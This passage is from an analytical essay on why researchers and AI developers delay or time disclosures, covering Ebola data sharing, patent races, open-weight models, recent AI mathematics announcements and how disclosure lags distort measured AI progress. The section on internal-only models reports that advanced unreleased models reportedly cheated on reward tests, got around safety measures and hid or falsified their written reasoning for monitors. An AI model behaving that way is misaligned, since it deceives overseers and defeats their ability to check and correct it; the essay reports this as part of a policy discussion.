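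None of these surveys covered frontier developers, which have much more at stake commercially than a university lab. Suppose publishing a training method is worth 2 to a company in publicity and recruitment, and the market the method could help it win is worth 100. Even if the company were certain to lose the credit by waiting, it should publish only if publishing lowered its chance of winning that market by less than 2 percentage points. Fear of losing credit, which strongly motivates academics to publish, would therefore hardly affect such a company's decision.

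### Ebola sequences and the journals' promise

During an epidemic, withholding results mostly harms people who are not competing to publish. In June 2014, a few months into the West African Ebola epidemic, a team that included Yozwiak, Schaffner and Sabeti sequenced 99 virus genomes from patients in Sierra Leone and immediately made them public. The sequences confirmed that the virus had arrived from Guinea, and indicated that people were catching it from each other rather than from bats. They also showed where the viral genome was mutating, which matters for designing tests, vaccines and treatments.

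Then no new sequences became public for three months, although laboratories around the world had received thousands of samples. Cases peaked in September at 950 a week, according to GloPID-R's *Data Sharing during the West Africa Ebola Public Health Emergency* (2018). Researchers following the virus's evolution had almost no recent data at the height of the epidemic.

Competition for credit was one of several causes. Bedford Lab's *Scientific publishing practices*, by a group that analysed some of the genomes, attributes the gap largely to the difficulty of shipping samples out of West Africa. GloPID-R's report, based on 26 interviews, lists weak health systems, patient privacy, unclear responsibilities and commercial interests alongside the pressure to publish first. Because so many problems occurred together, nobody can say how many infections earlier sequences would have prevented.

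The clearest delays came after sequencing, while a paper was under review. *Nature* received one paper, describing 175 genomes, on 30 January 2015. According to Bedford Lab, the sequences did not become public until shortly before the paper came out on 13 May, more than three months later. The team behind a second paper released its 179 genomes about a month after submitting it. A third team released most of its 232 genomes as it sequenced them, months before publication, and was still able to publish its paper, so the long wait was a choice about publishing rather than a technical necessity.

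Many scientists feared that a journal would reject a paper if its data or findings were already public. That fear lowers q in the simple inequality, because a team that discloses early might lose the final prize even if no rival beats it. Journals could remove this penalty. *Developing Global Norms for Sharing Data and Results during Public Health Emergencies* (Modjarrad, Moorthy and colleagues, 2016) reports that representatives of major biomedical journals agreed at a World Health Organization meeting in September 2015 that early disclosure in an emergency would not count against a paper. In February 2016, more than 30 journals and funders publicly endorsed sharing data and preprints in health emergencies.

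The next test was the Zika epidemic. Johansson, Reich and colleagues (2018) found in *Preprints* that 3.8 percent of journal articles on Zika had first appeared as preprints, compared with 2.7 percent for Ebola, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The rate was 7.8 percent for publishers that had signed the statement and 1.7 percent for the others, but the signatories' rate was already higher before they signed. The preprints that did appear were useful, with a median lead of about 150 days over the journal version. Of the Zika preprints that later became articles, 46 percent contained new data, compared with 7 percent for Ebola.

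Johansson and colleagues thought that most scientists either did not know they could post preprints or still believed that doing so would endanger publication. A promise that preprints would not endanger publication could not sway researchers who had not heard of it or did not trust it. Even those who trusted it would have had reasons to wait, because rivals could use the data to publish first, and universities and funders gave most of the credit for the journal paper.

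Genome scientists had found a more complete solution in 1996, when the leaders of the Human Genome Project agreed to release long stretches of DNA sequence within 24 hours of producing them. In return, each laboratory kept the right to publish the first analysis of its own complete dataset. Yozwiak and colleagues proposed a similar deal for epidemics, in which other researchers would respect a team's publication plans for perhaps six months. Such a deal narrows the gap between p and q, because the team can disclose its data without losing the chance to publish first. But it depends on people who know each other and expect to meet again, and each epidemic brings together a new group.

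Without such a deal, sharing during COVID-19 depended on goodwill. Researchers shared the virus's genome within days, and more than 30 publishers signed a new statement on sharing in early 2020. But later commitments to share data and preprints fell short, according to the Research on Research Institute's *Commitments to early sharing of research and data during the pandemic*. The Royal Society's *COVID-19 research freely accessible, but research data sharing and preprinting are low* (2021) reports the institute's recommendation to make preprints mandatory and reward the researchers who post them. This would give researchers more credit for a partial result, which the journals' promise had not done.

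Virus sequences help most when every laboratory can compare them, so scientists have to share them with rivals. A government, however, can act on a confidential report about a dangerous AI capability, and if competitors learn nothing from the report, the developer keeps its lead. The private channel that O'Brien and colleagues proposed would therefore remove the competitive reason for silence, as long as developers trusted the government to keep their secrets and did not expect it to block their products in response.

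## Why researchers share when they are stuck or behind

A team that has stopped making progress has less of a lead to protect, so it gains less from secrecy. In the earlier example, a team that waited lost 0.4 of the 2 units of credit for its partial result, but it had a 70 percent chance of winning the final prize, compared with 50 percent if it published. It therefore published only if the prize was worth less than 2 units.

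Now suppose the team gets stuck. Its chance of winning if it waits falls to 52 percent, but its chance after publishing stays at 50 percent because somebody else may supply the missing idea. Silence now protects only 2 percentage points, and the team should publish when

0.4 > 0.02 × V.

That holds for any final prize worth less than 20, ten times the previous limit. If the delay also gives rivals time to find the partial result, so that the team can expect to keep only half the credit if it waits, the limit rises to 50.

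The example depends on outsiders being able to help. If getting stuck lowered both chances by 18 points, the gap between them would stay the same and the team would be as secretive as before. But a team that is almost certain to lose should publish even if nobody can help. If its chance of winning is 2 percent, publishing can lower that chance by at most 2 points, so the limit is again at least 20.

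### Looking for a collaborator or for followers

A researcher with an unfinished discovery may want help finishing it, or may want others to take up the topic independently. Jiang, Thursby and Thursby (2012) model these aims separately in *Scientific Disclosure and the Faces of Competition* and find that they lead to different behaviour.

A researcher who has a partial result and wants a collaborator can tell nobody, tell only trusted colleagues who won't compete, or tell the whole field. Telling the field brings immediate credit and more possible collaborators, but anyone who hears may try to finish the problem first. Telling trusted colleagues carries no risk in the model, so the researcher always tells them. They therefore hear of the result before outsiders do, and sometimes outsiders never hear of it.

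Jiang and colleagues worked out what would happen under about four million combinations of assumptions. Researchers who were less able than all their colleagues collaborated in 37 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for those who were more able than all of them. But the weakest researchers told the whole field in 83 percent of cases and the strongest in 87 percent. The strongest risk little by being open because few people will try to race them. After they disclosed, a competitor entered in under 2 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent for the weakest. These are percentages of the combinations tested, so they don't predict how often real scientists share.

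The model therefore supports the idea that researchers who need help collaborate more, but not that they are more open with everyone. It also tests what happens when a team gets stuck only indirectly, because each researcher's ability is fixed and nobody in the model starts well and then stalls.

Researchers in this version are most open about their less important discoveries, because important ones are more likely to attract competitors. When the weakest researchers disclosed a discovery of high value relative to their alternatives, a competitor entered in 20 percent of cases, compared with less than 1 percent when the relative value was low.

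In one version of the model, a researcher wants followers and gains standing from each person who takes up the topic, even if one of them solves the problem first. The researcher announces earlier when the topic is more novel, the opposite of what happens when competitors are unwelcome. Having able colleagues makes the researcher announce later, but still before finishing. These results are less certain because Jiang and colleagues marked their simulations of this version as incomplete.

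An AI developer competing for a market is probably more like a researcher who fears competitors. If so, it is least likely to openly share its most important partial results. A university group that wants its topic to become fashionable may share its most important partial results most readily.

### Polymath and Fermat's Last Theorem

Jiang and colleagues based the version with followers on informal interviews with computer scientists and mathematicians. Marie Thursby, one of the team, said in Georgia Tech's summary of the 2018 survey that scientists in those fields often announce that they cannot solve a problem, hoping that others will start working on related ones. She suggested that mathematical results are more modular, which makes it easier to build on other people's work and to see who did what.

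The interviews show that the custom exists, but not how common it is. The custom also doesn't make a field open about its results, since computer scientists were the least open in the survey.

The Polymath Project shows how much outside help can achieve. In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to look for a simpler proof of a theorem about multidimensional noughts and crosses. He announced a solution within six weeks. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) reports that 27 mathematicians had by then contributed more than 800 comments. According to Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL*, Gowers said the work went quickly because a line of reasoning that looks promising to one expert often looks plainly hopeless to another.

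Polymath is weaker evidence about why people share. Gowers chose the problem to test a way of working, and mathematicians had known since 1991 that the theorem was true, so contributors were not giving up the chance to prove it first. Six professional mathematicians did most of the work. Terence Tao, one of the six, pointed out that a public record of every contribution makes it hard to steal credit. He also thought the method might suit famous conjectures less well, because experts already know which approaches fail.

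The prize for proving a famous conjecture can be large enough that even a stuck researcher won't share the work publicly. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret for years, and according to Akcigit and Liu he published an old paper every six months so that colleagues would not guess what he was doing. When referees found a mistake in his proof, other mathematicians asked him to release the proof, but he refused for fear that someone would use his ideas to finish first. He got help privately from a former student, Richard Taylor, and together they repaired the proof in 1994. In the terms of Jiang and colleagues' model, Wiles shared the flawed proof with a trusted colleague rather than the whole field.

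None of this evidence measures whether researchers become more likely to disclose once their progress slows. The 2018 survey asked how far along a project was when researchers first disclosed results, which doesn't show whether the project was stuck. A direct test would compare the dates of a team's disclosures with dated records of its progress, including the months when it made none. For now, the idea that researchers share when they are stuck is plausible, but it is supported only by interviews and a few cases.

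### Publishing to block a rival's patent

The evidence about researchers who are behind is more direct. An inventor can patent only something that is new and not obvious given what is already public. Parchomovsky argued in *Publish or Perish* (2000) that a company losing a patent race may therefore do better by publishing than by trying to win. If its paper makes the leader's invention unpatentable, the losing company can keep using the technology without paying for a licence.

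Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000), in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*, worked out when this pays. Let x be the value of the full patent and α the fraction of that value left after the trailing company publishes. Let v be what the company can earn from the technology that publication makes free for everyone, and b its chance of overtaking the leader. It should publish when

v > b(1 − α)x.

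The right side is the patent value the company would destroy by publishing, multiplied by its chance of winning the patent. Suppose the patent is worth 100, publication would cut that to 40, and the free technology is worth 10 to the trailing company. The company should then publish if its chance of overtaking the leader is below about 17 percent (10/60). As in the earlier inequality, a company with a reasonable chance of winning should keep quiet.

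Lichtman and colleagues doubted that trailing companies in the United States would often publish to block a leader's patent. The law then favoured whoever had thought of an invention first, and gave that inventor a year to file after somebody else published, so a company that was hopelessly behind could rarely block the leader in time. The trailing company might also show the leader its unpublished article and agree to suppress it in return for a cheap licence. Outsiders would then learn nothing.

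A company that is behind in a patent race may publish even if it still hopes to win. Baker and Mezzetti (2005), in *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race*, point out that publishing raises the standard for a patent. The leader must then do more work before it can file, which extends the race and gives others time to catch up.

A later change in US law made it possible to test whether trailing companies behave this way. For applications filed from March 2013, the patent went to the first inventor to file, so a rival's publication could block an inventor up to the filing date. Valentine, Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *Strategic Scientific Disclosure*, compared the scientific papers of 821 companies before and after the change. They classed a company as trailing in a technology, as IBM was in aircraft, if that technology made up an unusually small share of its patents compared with other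 companies active in the field.

After the law changed, companies published 2.5 percent more in the fields where they trailed, relative to their other fields. Heavily indebted companies increased their publications by about 3 percent, while the others showed no clear change. Patent examiners also began rejecting more of the competitors' applications as obvious or not new, which suggests that the tactic worked. Publications in trailing and other fields had followed similar trends before the change, and the effect vanished when Valentine and colleagues randomly chose which fields to label as trailing.

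However, the effect is small. These companies published about 38 papers a year on average, so a 2.5 percent rise across all their fields would mean roughly one extra paper. A small share of patents is also only a rough sign that a company is behind in research, since it may just patent less in that field. Trailing companies seem to publish strategically, but this accounts for little of what companies publish.

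### Giving away models from behind

An AI developer that is behind can give away its model as well as publish papers. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, Chinese developers won users and attention around the world with open models that were worse than those of the leading American companies. Few customers will pay for a weaker model, but letting anyone download and modify it gives them something the leaders don't offer.

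Developers who argue publicly for open weights mostly cite benefits to customers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) summarises a July 2026 letter in which a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations argued that open weights make models easier to adapt, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. Being behind is not one of these stated reasons, but stronger competition and easier switching between suppliers both help a company that is behind win customers from the leader.

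Other explanations do not depend on a company's position in the race. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a cycle in which wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements, which attract more users. By then, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China* (2026) adds that Chinese companies left much of the cost of running their models to foreign cloud providers. A company short of chips or money could want that arrangement even if its model were the best in the world.

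*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) treats a company's decision to open its model as a trade-off between outside contributions and immediate revenue. A small company with few products that work with its model prefers to sell access. A company that dominates the market for such products gains little from outside contributions because its own resources are so much larger. The companies with the most reason to open their models are therefore between these two, and they don't necessarily have the weakest technology.

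Recent policy changes also show that being behind doesn't fully explain why companies share their models. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese developers are closing their models because they need the income. Meta made the weights of its Llama models widely available through 2025, then released Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights. OpenAI has released open-weight models while keeping its flagship models proprietary. Some other large companies also open only their smaller or older models, according to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025). Whether a company is leading or trailing, the models it gives away are usually not the most capable in existence, so they show outsiders a level of capability that some developer has already passed.

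### Dead ends that nobody reports

Researchers who are stuck may share the part of their work that succeeded, but they have little reason to report what failed. They get almost no credit for a dead end, so c in the partial-result inequality is close to zero. Publishing it then helps the team only if it raises the team's chance of winning, and telling rivals which approaches to avoid usually lowers that chance.

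Akcigit and Liu model two companies trying to develop a drug that may turn out not to work. Each can switch to a less valuable project that is certain to succeed eventually. A company that learns that the drug doesn't work switches without telling its rival, because a rival that knew would switch too and compete with it.

Using figures from the pharmaceutical industry, Akcigit and Liu estimate that the two companies would spend $499 million per successful drug, compared with $382 million if they shared their failures. Each would spend around ten months on research the other already knew was useless. The incentive to hide failure remains even if the project with the certain payoff would earn only $1 in profit. In their example, competition for that dollar costs the companies $19.3 million, or 12 percent of what they could have earned by cooperating.

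Hidden failures can also make companies abandon good ideas. In the same example, the weaker company starts out believing the drug has a 17 percent chance of working. Because its rival may have found a dead end and kept quiet, the company lowers that estimate to about 6 percent after three years without news. It then gives up, even if the drug would have worked.

Akcigit and Liu propose paying companies to report their dead ends. If the project with a guaranteed return would earn $1 million, a payment of $500,000 from the stronger company to the weaker one would be enough for a reported failure, and $200,000 would be enough in the other direction. Their scheme assumes that a company can prove its failure, which is easier for a toxic compound than for an AI training method that might have worked with more computing power.

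Researchers rarely publish their false starts, so outsiders may keep watching an approach long after the teams that tried it have given up. Polymath is an exception, because its participants left their false starts where anyone could read them.

### Who is left in the published record

If stalled and trailing teams are more willing to publish, their work will make up a larger share of published research than of all research under way. Suppose half of all teams with a partial result are stalled. If stalled teams publish 60 percent of the time and advancing teams 20 percent, three-quarters of the published partial results will come from stalled teams. These numbers are invented, but stalled teams will be overrepresented whenever they publish at a higher rate than advancing teams.

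An outsider who judged the field by those papers would think it was struggling with problems some teams had already solved. The bias could be small. The only direct measurement here is the 2.5 percent rise in papers from trailing companies, and the evidence on stalled teams consists of models, interviews and individual cases.

The bias could disappear, or even reverse, if leaders have their own reasons to publish. They may want to recruit researchers who care about being named on papers. Valentine and colleagues cite evidence that companies publish more when investors want to know about their research, and that companies publishing AI research benefit when others build on it.

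Leaders may also publish to discourage competitors. Lichtman and colleagues show that a company ahead in a patent race can gain by revealing its progress, because rivals who see how far behind they are may quit. Valentine and colleagues describe a study of drug companies by Zhang that fits this. Competitors became less likely to start trials in the same area after a leading company disclosed its trial results, but more likely to after a trailing company did.

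A leader can show its strength without revealing its method. Lichtman and colleagues give the example of an inventor with a secret process for treating metal, who could prove that the process works by selling the treated metal. Patent law discouraged this, because the sale could count against the inventor's own later patent application. An AI developer that relies on secrecy rather than patents does not face that penalty. It can publish a model's test scores to show outsiders a capability while giving rivals little help in reproducing it.

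## How AI developers have timed their announcements

OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced mathematical results from models that nobody outside the company could use. When a capability is announced this way, outsiders see evidence of it after a short lag and can use the model after a longer one. In the best-known cases before 2025, OpenAI revealed the capability by releasing the model, so the two lags were the same length.

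### The dated cases

Buck's essay *How useful is the information you get*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives figures for two of those older cases. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about seven months after it finished pretraining the model. Any deliberate delay was shorter than that, because OpenAI still had to turn the pretrained model into a usable assistant and test it. OpenAI also kept quiet for at least ten months about the reasoning method behind o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The method already existed in November 2023 under the name Q*.

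In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students (*Our First Proof submissions*, OpenAI, 2026). That was enough for a gold medal, which 67 of the 630 human contestants won, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad*. The problems were new that month, so the result was at most a few weeks old when OpenAI announced it. OpenAI's Noam Brown wrote, in a post reproduced by the software developer Willison, that people at frontier developers usually know about new capabilities months before anyone else, but that this result had surprised even many of his colleagues.

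The model probably had the skill a little before it earned the score. Hsu, a member of the team, told Scientific American that an internal test had already made gold look possible. OpenAI kept the model private. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* reports that Wei, who led the team, called it strictly a research project and said the company had no plans to release anything similar in the coming months.

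By August 2026 OpenAI was announcing research results in the same way. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described work by an internal version of its next major model, Astra. The company released Astra about five weeks later, the same week Axios published *AI is changing math* (2026).

By then OpenAI had a stronger internal model, which it had been training since 28 August. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how agents running on this model solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion by proving that a smoothly moving fluid can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. The agents found the proof on 5 September, and OpenAI published it three days later. On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model had solved more than 100 other open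 problems. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts at once, introduced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that he worked with an unreleased version of Claude, found the proof late on Sunday 15 November and published it on Friday 20 November. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had released its model by 24 November, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

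| Capability | Date inside the company | Date made public | Lag | Release of the model | Influence on the timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's general ability | August 2022, end of pretraining | March 2023 | About 7 months | March 2023 | Further training and testing |
| Reasoning method behind o1 | By November 2023 | September 2024 | At least 10 months | September 2024 | Secrecy about the method |
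| Gold-medal Olympiad mathematics | July 2025, contest | July 2025, score | Under a month | None planned for several months | New result from a research project |
| Mythos Preview's hacking skill | 24 February 2026, first use by staff | 7 April 2026, test results | 42 days | Selected organisations only | Testing and the risk of misuse |
| Navier–Stokes proof | 5 September 2026 | 8 September 2026 | 3 days | None by 24 November | Rumours about rivals |
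| OpenAI's first 100 or so other results | 28 August to 21 September 2026 | 6 October 2026, manuscripts | 15 to 39 days | None by 24 November | Advice from mathematicians |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 15 November 2026 | 20 November 2026 | 5 days | None by 24 November | Possibly Anthropic's share sale |

The lags in the table start from different events, so their apparent fall from months to days is not directly comparable across cases. GPT-4's lag runs from the end of pretraining, while those for the two famous proofs run from when somebody had a finished proof. The Navier–Stokes lag is 11 days rather than three if counted from the start of the model's training, and Anthropic's may be much longer by that measure. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported on 10 August that an unreleased research version of Claude had failed to prove the Riemann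 hypothesis but had made progress on a related question. If Alpöge used that version in November, the model was at least three months old when it produced the proof.

Most of the 2026 dates come from the developers or their staff, and the figures for GPT-4 and o1 are an outsider's estimates.

### What each kind of disclosure reveals

Outsiders learned about OpenAI's internal model in stages. On 8 September they learned that it existed and that it could solve a very hard problem when the company used enormous resources. About 10,000 agents worked at once to find the Navier–Stokes proof, using roughly 130 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model produces. A demonstration like this shows the best a model can do with such resources, but it is little evidence of what the model can do routinely.

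The announcement on 21 September showed that the model's skill was broad, since the 100 problems came from most areas of mathematics. The manuscripts of 6 October showed that the results also took little computing or prompting. Constantin reported in *OpenAI maths release* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that the papers fell into 372 families of results. Each result took about as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking, and nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent.

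If each family answers one problem, those figures imply that the model solved about 9 percent of the problems it tried. September's proof had suggested that such work needed thousands of agents running at once, but October's papers suggested that an ordinary customer could do some of it once the model was on sale. Although the October papers came four weeks later, they were more useful for judging how soon the capability would matter outside OpenAI.

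OpenAI still had not disclosed the model or its training method. It published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Mathematicians could check the proofs, many of which were in a form a computer can verify, but they could not test whether the model would do as well on problems they chose.

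Disclosing a method gives a different kind of warning, about how easily rivals could follow and how much further the approach might go. Buck gives the example of the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how best to divide computing power between making a model larger and training it on more text. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew these laws before DeepMind published them, and outsiders could have forecast AI progress better if they had known them too. Buck also heard that OpenAI wrongly believed other companies already knew its reasoning method. A developer can therefore misjudge whether its rivals know its methods, and a government that asks a company how long its lead will last may get a sincere but mistaken answer.

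A race can start even when outsiders learn only that a capability exists. On 1 September OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. It began its own attempt the same day, also encouraged by its new model's high test scores, and had the Navier–Stokes proof four days later. OpenAI later realised that the rumour concerned Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. The rumour exaggerated their progress, but it helped to bring about a solution to one of the prize problems. O'Brien and colleagues had this danger in mind when they proposed that developers should report dangerous capabilities privately.

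Releasing a model tells outsiders the most, because they can then test it themselves, but it also gives the capability to anyone who wants to misuse it. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic instead published detailed test results and gave only a limited group access. Defenders learned how serious the problem was while most attackers still had no access to the model.

### Competition, approval and money

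OpenAI moved quickly to publish the Navier–Stokes proof when it believed that rivals had the same result. By the company's account, it finished checking the proof on 6 September, contacted Alpöge and Buckmaster, and offered to publish at the same time. It learned only then that they had solved the Euler problem instead, and it published two days later. OpenAI said it published to inform the world about the pace of AI progress. That may well be true, but that purpose did not require publishing within three days.

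OpenAI seems to have held other results from the same model for longer. If the October release included the first hundred or so, as seems likely, OpenAI held them for between two and nearly six weeks. It had no known rival for most of them, so the longer delay fits the theory that researchers publish faster when they fear being scooped. However, hundreds of papers take longer to prepare than one, and criticism of the September announcement had given OpenAI a reason to be more careful.

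OpenAI spent part of that extra time deciding how to publish. It consulted an independent panel of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study, which issued guidelines on 29 September, a week before the release. OpenAI followed several of them by putting the papers in a public repository, giving each one its own citation, and promising to keep earlier versions available when it corrected mistakes. The papers took longer to appear as a result, but OpenAI had already announced on 21 September that the results existed. Other companies could also announce a capability first and then take time over the details.

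OpenAI rejected the panel's most far-reaching request, that developers stop testing advanced mathematical problems on private models. The panel feared "a two-tier system" in which companies outpace everyone else in the field. OpenAI replied that it needed to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop tools for those fields, according to TechSpot.

The panel's request makes sense as a way to protect mathematics, but it could weaken early warning. In September and October, mathematical results were the main public evidence of how capable OpenAI's internal model was. If the company had stopped giving the model hard problems and still not released it, outsiders would have known less about a model that was just as capable. Releasing the model sooner would both protect mathematics and preserve early warning, but only if the company could release it safely.

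Alpöge's announcement shows how approval and money can affect timing. After finding the proof on a Sunday night, Alpöge messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask about announcing it. Anthropic was days away from an initial public offering that raised $81 billion. Its shares began trading that Thursday, and Alpöge published the next day. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026) quotes Alpöge as calling the timing "horrible" but saying that waiting longer would have been unbearable.

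The order of events suggests that the share sale caused the delay, but checking the proof could also explain it, since five days is not long to check such a proof. Alpöge's work with Claude had produced more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge admitted to publishing before mastering the mathematics around the argument. The sale could also have affected the timing in either direction. A famous proof might have raised the share price, so Anthropic had a reason to announce it before the sale. But companies can be sued for misleading investors, which is a reason to avoid dramatic new claims during a sale.

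Alpöge published the proof on a personal website, and the desire for credit seems to have mattered as much as any company plan. Employers have a reason to allow announcements, because a company that never does may struggle to recruit researchers who want recognition. That pressure is probably strongest for a result like the Riemann hypothesis, which makes its discoverer famous. It is much weaker for a training improvement that only specialists would appreciate, or for a test showing that a model can help build a weapon.

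A company with a secure lead can resist most of these pressures. Buck expects competition to keep shortening the time before release for now, but thinks the trend could reverse if one company's models began to speed up its research and put it clearly ahead. That company could then use its best models privately and sell weaker ones. AI Frontiers warned in 2025 that some of the most important systems might never reach the public.

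### The debate over internal-only models

By November 2026, people inside the companies were seriously discussing that possibility, though mainly for safety reasons. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions told Mills that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some people argued for keeping future frontier models internal, and others for not training new ones at all.

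They were concerned about keeping control of the models. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting around safety measures. Developers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning completely or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. A company has good reason not to release a model to millions of customers if it cannot tell what the model is trying to do.

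Keeping a model internal removes only some of the danger. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility also covers training and internal use. Unreleased models have recently caused some of the industry's most serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outsiders can also gain access. According to AI Frontiers, a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in 2025. Companies also use internal models to help build the next generation, so a hidden fault could pass from one model to its successors.

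Some employees told Mills they feared the executives making the decision would put profits ahead of safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and pointed out that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Neither response settles whether the strongest models should stay internal. Either choice could be profitable, since a company can earn money by selling a model or by keeping it to speed up its own research.

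As a compromise, companies could keep their models internal and sell products built on them for business, science and mathematics. Customers would get many of the benefits, and the company could limit what each product does. But Buck points out that as developers sell more finished applications, outsiders learn less about the underlying systems. Someone using a product for chemists might learn a lot about how well the model does chemistry but nothing about whether it can break into computers.

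An internal-only policy would therefore leave outsiders with no date by which they could expect to test a model themselves, whereas a delayed release only pushes that date back. Outsiders would depend on what the company chooses to publish, on leaks, and on legal duties such as California's requirement for regular reports on the risks of internally used models.

Safety reasons for withholding a model do not usually justify hiding its existence. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release but still published its test results. An exception is when describing a dangerous skill would show others what to look for, in which case the developer can tell a government privately. A company that cites safety for withholding a model and also says nothing about the model's abilities should have to explain that silence separately.

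### Are the lags getting shorter?

Buck argues that OpenAI probably can't hold back a leading model for seven months any more, because rivals have caught up since it launched ChatGPT. Buck estimates that an employee's inside knowledge is now worth about as much as knowing everything a well-connected outsider will know in two and a half months. Employees Buck asked gave similar estimates.

That estimate measures how useful the information is for making AI safer, not how long companies keep it secret. Buck is also unusually well informed for an outsider, talking to employees of frontier developers all the time and sometimes hearing important secrets from them. A civil servant who relies on press releases may be much further behind.

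The recent lags in the table are shorter, but most of them concern mathematics, where developers have unusually little to lose by publishing. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis earns a great deal of credit, which a rival could claim first at any time, and it reveals almost nothing about how Anthropic trained Claude. A new training method earns less fame and helps competitors more, so developers have more reason to delay publishing it. The table has only one case of a training method, with a lag of at least ten months.

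The table also has only one case of a clearly dangerous skill, the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, with a lag of 42 days, and one case cannot show a trend. The table leaves out anything that developers have not yet disclosed, so the longest current lags may be missing.

The time before release is even harder to judge. OpenAI released Astra about five weeks after publishing results from an internal version, which supports Buck's view that competition forces companies to release quickly. Astra's stronger successor was still unreleased on 24 November, 88 days after its training began. That is well short of GPT-4's seven months, and OpenAI has said that it is working to release the model responsibly. But if both leading companies decide that their best models are too dangerous to sell, neither will lose customers to the other by waiting. The time before release could then grow even though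 no company has a secure lead, a possibility that Buck's argument does not include.

If research sped up, outsiders would be further behind even if the delay before announcements stayed the same. For example, if AI made research three times as fast, someone who learned of new capabilities two months late would be behind by as much progress as now takes six months.

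## How disclosure timing distorts measured progress

Someone who hears of every AI advance six months late can still measure how fast AI is improving, but if the delay changes, the measured pace will be wrong. Progress will seem to slow when companies start holding models back and to surge when they release them, even if their researchers work at the same rate throughout.

### A steady trend seen through a changing delay

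Suppose the best capability inside companies rises by g points a year, and the disclosure lag at time t is L(t) years. Outsiders at time t see what companies had at t − L(t), so the slope they observe is

g(1 − L′),

where L′ is the yearly change in the lag.

Suppose g is 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that combines many benchmark scores. This is close to the recent pace. With a constant lag of six months, the best model outsiders know about is 7 points behind the best in existence, but L′ is zero, so outsiders still measure the correct rate of progress. If the lag grows from three months to nine over a year, L′ is 0.5 and outsiders see only 7 points of progress that year. If the lag then falls back to three months within a quarter, outsiders see a gain of 10.5 points in that quarter, although the companies gained only 3.5.

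An observer of those fifteen months would conclude that the rate of progress had halved and then increased sixfold. The measured total of 17.5 points would still be right, because the disclosure lag was as long at the end as at the start. Trends over longer periods are therefore more reliable, but they take longer to show a real change.

A shrinking lag can create only a limited amount of apparent progress, because the lag cannot fall below zero. Under the formula, a company that starts nine months behind in its disclosures can add at most 10.5 points by catching up. For progress to look k times as fast as it is, the lag must fall by k − 1 years per year. A nine-month lag could therefore make progress look twice as fast for nine months, but seven times as fast for only six weeks. A shrinking lag alone cannot explain an acceleration that lasts longer than this.

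Even when the lag is constant, outsiders notice a real change of pace late. Any speed-up from OpenAI's reasoning method, for example, was at least ten months old by the time customers could measure it in o1. Estimates of when a trend changed are also rough. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by Epoch AI, the research group that compiles the ECI, dates a 90 percent acceleration in the index's best score to April 2024. On a test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, a 40 percent acceleration came six months later, in October 2024.

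More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. If a company releases a model every six months, its latest public model is on average three months old. With monthly releases, the average is two weeks. Switching to monthly releases therefore removes about two and a half months of lag, which produces a one-time gain of nearly 3 ECI points. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) guarded against this by drawing straight lines between successive record-setting models and comparing them day by day. Three of its four measures still showed an acceleration, which fitted best as a separate, steeper trend for reasoning models. But the data dated models by their release, so the method could not correct for the time they spent inside a company beforehand.

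### Correcting for results that are not public yet

Health agencies face a similar problem when they count cases of a disease. Doctors report some cases within a day and others after several weeks, so the count for the latest week is always too low. The agencies correct it with

estimated total = cases reported so far / share normally reported by this age.

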